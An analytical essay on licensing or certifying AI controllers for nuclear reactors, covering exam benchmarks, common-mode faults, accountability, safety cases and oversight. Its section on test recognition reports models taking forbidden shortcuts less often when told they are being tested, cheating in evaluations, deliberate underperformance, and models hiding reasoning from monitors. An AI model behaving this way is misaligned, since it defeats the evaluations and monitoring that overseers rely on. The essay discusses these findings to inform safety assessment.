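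The reply is weaker for jobs that use more of the model's generality. Suppose a control-room assistant reads the alarms and the operator's typed questions, then picks one of 200 approved procedures. Engineers can review all 200 outputs in advance, but they can't review every input, because alarms can come in any combination and operators can type anything. An approved procedure can also be dangerous at the wrong moment, so engineers still need to show that the model chooses well. If the assistant may also answer in its own words, they can't review every output in advance either.

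EASA asks how the developer selected and labelled the training data and whether the data represent the intended use. A plant that buys a large commercial model usually cannot answer, because the supplier keeps the training data secret and chose them for other purposes. The plant can collect its own test data and build limits around the model, but it cannot carry out the early steps of EASA's W-shaped process.

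Innocuity is even harder to show. The landing network may have a few unspecified behaviors, but a general-purpose model confined to choosing procedures can still write programs, imitate an engineer's style and generate arguments for its choice. The applicant would have to show that none of these abilities could do harm. Removing network access and free text would address many of them, and retraining a smaller model for the one job would address more. But both measures also remove much of the reason for buying a general-purpose model.

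## Whether an AI system could hold an operator's role

A plant that pays for a general-purpose model wants it to cope with situations nobody described in advance. Reactor operators and pilots already do that, and regulators license them without a specification of how their minds work. Some engineers have therefore proposed treating AI systems in the same way. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in 2019 for adapting human licensing examinations to autonomous systems. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

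1. Regulators approve operators on their performance in training and examinations.
2. An examiner can put an AI system through far more scenarios than any person.
3. So a regulator can approve an AI system in the same way, on better evidence.

Suppose a small reactor supplies a remote town with heat and electricity. An AI controller adjusts its power to match the town's demand by moving one group of control rods, and a separate protection system can drop all the rods. The owner has 20 such reactors and asks the regulator to license the same controller at each, in place of the people who now adjust the power. Regulators already discuss such uses. NRC's *Me, Myself, and AI*, a session at its 2026 conference, covered AI in remote and autonomous operation, and its speakers included the chief engineer of Westinghouse's eVinci microreactor.

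An AI controller could give a regulator stronger evidence from simulator tests than any human candidate has. A human operator faces two or three scenarios in the NRC's simulator test. With 100 simulators running at once, the controller could go through 30,000 one-hour scenarios in under two weeks, which would take a person about 15 years of full-time work. If the controller made no serious mistakes, the examiner could be 95 per cent confident that its rate of serious mistakes is below 1 in 10,000 scenarios of that kind.

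The first premise omits that regulators, besides watching people perform, assume that people bring everyday judgement to the job. A score is weaker evidence when that judgement is missing.

### Language models on operators' tasks

Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, tested a language model on the separate fundamentals exam that the NRC used until 2021. They chose Gemma 4 31B, an open model that runs on a single workstation, because power companies often cannot send plant documents to an outside supplier. They used 14 past exams with 697 usable questions, about a fifth of which included a diagram. The pass mark was 80 per cent, the same as for people.

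| Version of the model | Correct answers | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.9% | 0 of 14 |
| Original, with the best handbook extracts | 64.6% | 0 of 14 |
| Retrained on examination questions | 75.6% | 4 of 14 |
| Retrained, with the best handbook extracts | 79.8% | 8 of 14 |

The retraining used 3,577 questions from the NRC's public question banks, each with a worked explanation by a stronger model. The researchers first removed every question that appeared word for word in the 14 papers. Some reworded versions remained, so the scores may be slightly too high.

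The best commercial models are far more capable than this one and will probably soon be able to pass a written paper on reactor physics. The results are more useful for showing what a pass means. A candidate with an 80 per cent chance on each question passes a 50-question paper about 58 per cent of the time, which is close to the model's 8 out of 14. A person who barely passes has also had 18 months of training and takes several other tests, whereas a developer can train dozens of versions of a model and enter them all. A version with a 70 per cent chance on each question passes only about 8 per cent of papers, but if 30 such versions took the same paper and their scores varied independently, the chance that at least one passed would be more than 90 per cent. Examiners would therefore have to require the developer to name one version beforehand.

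The fundamentals paper also has no questions on a plant's own procedures and doesn't require candidates to operate anything. A few studies have tested action as well as knowledge. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for a laboratory rig that imitates a small reactor. The assistant helped with the change from idling to generating power, and asked for more information when the situation was unclear. Examiners would want to see that behaviour, but the test covered only one routine procedure.

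Lee and colleagues trained a model to move control rods in a simulator. This model more closely resembles the town's controller, although its errors grew when the rods started from a different position.

In 2024, Justas Andriuškevičius and Junzi Sun of Delft University of Technology tried language models on the work of an air traffic controller, another job that needs a licence. They simulated 120 conflicts, each with up to four aircraft about to come too close to each other. The best version resolved all but one. That is impressive, but with one failure in 120, an assessor could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that this version fails in fewer than about one conflict in 25.

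An examination for AI would have to be broader than the one for human operators. It would have to include questions too basic to ask a human candidate, such as whether a tank can be 130 per cent full.

### Twenty copies of one operator

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, notes that a fleet of autonomous vehicles does more harm than one bad driver when the same fault makes every vehicle choose unsafe actions. A shared fault can quickly cause widespread harm in ordinary software too. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at airlines and hospitals. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the incident as a warning to AI developers.

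Having one operator check another also works less well when both are copies of the same model. Suppose a human operator makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 shifts and a colleague catches nine out of ten such mistakes. The mistake then goes uncorrected in only one shift in 10,000. A second copy of the same model, checking the same readings as the first, will usually repeat the mistake, so the rate will stay close to one in 1,000.

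Using identical copies does help the examiner, because a weakness found in one is present in all 20, whereas human crews differ in their weaknesses. The owner could also install two different models at alternate sites, although that would double the examining and would not rule out mistakes that both models make.

Licensing also assumes that the person doing the job is the one who passed the test, but a retrained model may differ from the one that was tested. In a small example from the study by Hwang and colleagues, the original model did best with handbook extracts cut at the section headings, while the retrained model did best with extracts of a fixed length. Engineers who had tuned the system around the original model would have chosen the wrong setting for the retrained one.

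Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stop being true. For the town's controller, that would mean a new examination after every update. Repeating the examination would not be a great burden, because it takes only two weeks. Supplying new scenarios would be harder. If the developer learns which scenarios the old version failed and retrains the model on them, those scenarios are no longer a fair test of the new version.

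### When the candidate recognises the test

People tend to behave better when an examiner is in the room, and nuclear plants allow for this with random drug tests and everyday supervision. Some AI models now also behave differently in tests, though not always in the way an examiner would expect.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. With one extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The previous version had hardly reacted to the same line, going from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work tentative, since it took a couple of days and the figures come from one artificial task.

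*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. It found a gap in the other direction, with all six models doing worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its score substantially. Correct and incorrect statements of the purpose moved the score in opposite directions.

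These two studies suggest that tests can make a model look better or worse than it is, and that the direction may depend on what the model thinks the test is about. If so, an examiner cannot correct the results by subtracting a fixed margin. Anthropic's own measurements leave the same uncertainty. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43 per cent of the company's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of being tested to a choice it made. For three earlier models, the share was 32 to 36 per cent. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

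A high score may also come from cheating, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has caught models attempting in its evaluations. Models may also score low on purpose. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found that models could do this when prompted, but had no evidence at that time that they did so spontaneously.

The 30,000 scenarios are much weaker evidence if the town's controller can recognise tests, because only the scenarios it cannot tell from real work are informative. Suppose it never makes a serious mistake when it recognises a test, but makes one in every 100 scenarios when it does not. If it recognises 90 per cent of the scenarios, the other 3,000 will produce about 30 mistakes, and the examiner will certainly notice. If it recognises 99.9 per cent, only 30 scenarios remain, and it has about a three-in-four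 chance of getting through them all without a mistake.

This is a smaller worry for a narrow model. If the controller receives only six numbers from the plant, examiners can feed it recorded readings with real noise and gaps, so almost nothing in its input distinguishes the test from real operation. A general-purpose model that also reads messages, logs and the date receives far more information that could reveal a test.

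Regulators could rely less on the examination if they could reliably watch the system at work. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, describes three kinds of oversight: auditing a model before use, monitoring it during use and investigating afterwards. These correspond closely to an operator's examination, supervision on shift and the inquiry after an accident. Often a second model monitors an AI agent by reading the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works.

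That method is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), released on 2 December, reports that recent models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, are better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when asked, and more often get past a monitor that sees only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had anticipated. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that the institute has no figures for how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use, and that it still finds monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning to carry out.

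Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) reached a similar forecast in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* by studying how training affects a model's ability to reason without writing anything down. They expect that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. A regulator who licensed a controller in 2026 because its reasoning was easy to read should therefore not assume the same of its 2028 replacement.

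### Who answers for a mistake

In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. It later fined both the company and individual operators. A licensed operator can lose money, a career and, for a deliberate violation, their freedom, but an AI controller has none of these to lose. Developers can train a model to avoid whatever they penalise, but this training is part of building the model and doesn't hold anyone to account.

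Compensation is the easier part. In most countries with nuclear power, the law makes the company that runs the plant pay for the damage from an accident, whichever employee or supplier caused it, so a town beside the reactor would have the same claim whether an AI system or a person made the mistake.

If an AI system replaced the operator, the plant would lose someone with a personal reason to refuse a bad instruction. An operator who agrees to keep the reactor running despite a doubtful sensor, because the owner wants the output during high winter demand, risks their own licence. A model might refuse too, but the owner could then ask the developer for a version that refuses less often. A regulator can prevent this by controlling who may request changes and by holding named people at the owner and the developer responsible for each version.

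Naming a responsible person would not help if that person had no real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a machine they could hardly influence. If one remote operator oversees all 20 reactors and has ten seconds to overrule a command, that operator's signature protects the company more than the towns.

### Treating the AI as equipment

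Given these difficulties, many engineers would certify the AI only as equipment instead of licensing it. The licensed people would keep the responsibility. Certification would use evidence from the system's design and the safeguards around it, as well as from its performance, and so would depend less on whether the system behaves in service as it did in the test.

This works well for the controller as the owner first described it. Engineers can specify that it must bring the power to within 2 per cent of the target in half an hour, never exceed full power, and never change it by more than 1 per cent a minute. They may then notice that a conventional controller can do all that. If so, the nuclear regulators' advice to use the simplest adequate technology rules out the AI.

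The owner wants AI mainly for the rest of the operator's job. On a winter evening, for example, demand may be climbing while two temperature sensors disagree, the link to the remote centre keeps dropping out, and the town's backup boiler is dismantled. Equipment rules are based on the assumption that someone has fully specified the function, but nobody can specify the right response to every situation like this, and a tester can't check a requirement as general as "act sensibly".

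Supporters of the equipment view can argue that a job nobody can specify should stay with a person. That position is consistent, and it is the safer choice while the evidence is so thin. But it also means that no performance, however good, could ever count towards a wider role for an AI system. A system that did the job better than every crew in a thousand fair trials would still fail because the job had no specification.

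### Safety cases for reactors and for AI models

A safety case can hold both kinds of evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual form: a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. The owner's top claim might be that the controller is safe enough to adjust power at these 20 reactors. One branch of the argument would be that the protection system keeps the fuel intact whatever the controller does, supported by equipment tests. Another would be that the controller rarely leaves the town without heat, supported by the examination and supervised service. A reviewer can then see that public safety depends on the first branch, and that a mistake about test recognition would weaken only the second.

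The safety cases that AI developers write are a different sort of document, even though they share the name. In nuclear power and aviation, engineers break the main claim into claims about the parts of a fully specified system, and the argument then stays fixed until someone changes the design. Lee, Zhu and colleagues list three reasons why this doesn't carry over to modern AI:

- Developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it.
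- Many outputs have no agreed right answer, so developers compare the model with people or older systems that may never have gone through certification themselves.
- A company that builds on another firm's model may find that the supplier has changed it without notice.

A developer often argues that a model is incapable of something, such as giving serious help with a cyberattack. The town's owner can't use that argument, because a controller that couldn't move the rods would be useless. The owner has to show that the controller won't do damage even though it can, or that something else will stop it.

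Developers' evidence also relies heavily on testing and monitoring. Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a "core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases, but in the same paper they expect one of the main ways of monitoring to weaken. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains the limits of each of its methods, from fixed tests to adversarial audits. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. A nuclear regulator would treat these admissions as reasons to ask for a safeguard outside the model. Bloomfield and Rushby found no such safeguards in the corporate and national AI frameworks they examined in 2024. They compared the frameworks' reliance on adjusting the model itself to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

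An outside regulator examines a reactor's safety analysis, while an AI developer mostly judges its own. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and do not think the top two are feasible yet. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

### What the town's controller would need

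The owner would first define the controller's role. The controller may set the power between 40 and 100 per cent to follow the town's demand. It may not start the reactor, restart it after a shutdown or approve a departure from the licence. A licensed person at the remote centre would still make those decisions. The approval would name the site and the exact version of the model, much as an operator's licence names one facility.

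The hazard analysis would then trace the effects of each wrong command. The protection system covers the obvious hazard, too much power. It would not prevent a loss of heat in January or a worn-out rod drive, and all 20 reactors might cut their power together after receiving the same false weather forecast. Some hazards have simple remedies. If the rod drive can raise power by only about 1 per cent a minute, and the protection system acts at 110 per cent, a runaway increase from full power takes about ten minutes to trigger it. That gives a person a fair chance to intervene first, although the safety case should not depend on it.

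People who do not work for the developer would write the examination, and the developer would not see it beforehand. They would define in advance what counts as a serious error in each scenario, as the NRC's examiners do with critical tasks. They would include faults that human operators are not tested on, such as a sensor that repeats yesterday's readings or an instruction in the maintenance log to ignore a limit.

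A version that passed would go on to supervised work in three steps. First, the controller would receive live readings and propose commands that were not carried out, while engineers compared them with the operator's actions. Next, the operator would approve each command before it took effect. Finally, the controller would act while the operator watched. Engineers should count power changes instead of hours, because a night at steady power tests very little. At 20 changes a day, one reactor would provide 7,300 in a year. If none went seriously wrong, engineers could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the controller makes less than one serious mistake in about 2,400 changes.

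The first of those steps also helps with the problem of a system recognizing when it is being tested. Engineers can insert a recorded fault into the live readings sent to a copy of the system that controls nothing, then check whether the copy responds as the system did in the examination.

Its authority would stay limited after that. Equipment outside the AI would enforce the power range, and the AI would be unable to edit its limits, its logs or the maintenance schedule. If it lost contact with the remote centre, it would hold the power steady for an hour and then hand over to a conventional controller that keeps the reactor at a fixed level.

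Any change to the model's weights, instructions, surrounding software or sensors would require some re-examination. A retrained model would need the full examination and another period of supervised work at one reactor before it was used at the others. A new sensor of the same type might need only an afternoon of checks. Refuelling would also count as a change, because fresh fuel alters how strongly the control rods affect the reactor.

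The duties after an incident would fall on the owner and the developer. The owner would report every occasion when a person or the protection system had to overrule the controller, even if no one was harmed, and the developer would warn every other site. Both would keep the exact version of the model and a record of every input it received. Investigators could then replay the decision and change one reading at a time to see what caused it, which they can't do with a human operator.

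The regulator would also state in advance what would make it withdraw approval. Grounds might include a serious error that the developer cannot explain, good evidence that the controller behaves differently in tests and in service, any attempt by the controller to alter its own limits or records, or an undeclared update. Colleagues can cover the shifts when a regulator suspends one person's licence, but withdrawing the AI's approval would apply to all 20 copies on the same day and leave every town without its operator. Each reactor would therefore need its fixed-power controller in working order, and the company would need enough licensed people who still practised the job. Keeping them would use up part of the savings that attracted the owner to AI.

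Most of these conditions would suit any unusual equipment, but the unseen examination and the graded supervision come from licensing people. These two conditions would allow the controller's role to grow. If the owner later wanted the controller to restart the reactor after a shutdown, it would have to go through the same stages again for that task.

### Would such rules keep out useful systems?

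Purdue University waited more than two years for permission to replace the instruments on its tiny reactor. AI developers release new models every few months, so a developer might stop supporting a model before a regulator approved it. A plant that kept using the old version would also be left with its known faults and security holes.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, many of them about weapons and treaties. Critics of the comparison object that AI is used throughout the economy and that its development is fast and hard to predict. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Operator licensing is an example. Annual testing suits people, who change slowly, but makes little sense for a model that stays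 the same for 18 months and then changes completely in one update. Such a model should be re-examined after each update instead.

Speed also matters less in this job than in most, because the town's reactor will behave next year much as it does now, and its controller does not need to get better at unrelated tasks in the meantime. A tool that only searches documents needs none of these stages, as long as staff read the documents it finds.

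Still, delaying a good AI controller could allow accidents it would have prevented, and a rough calculation shows how many there might be. The NRC's benchmark is one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. If a good controller halved that risk, a two-year delay at 20 reactors would lead to 0.002 more accidents on average. If a bad one made accidents ten times as likely, and nobody noticed for two years, it would add 0.036. Assuming that the review would catch the bad one, the delay is worthwhile if the chance that the controller is bad is more than about 5 per cent. Given what is now known about learned controllers, few engineers would promise that the chance is lower than that.

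Whether an AI system could hold an operator's role depends on how safe the operation is without it. If the only pilot of a light aircraft collapses, everyone aboard will probably die unless a machine can land it. Even a system that failed in one of every ten such emergencies would save most of the people involved, and delaying its approval by two years could cause more deaths than its faults would.
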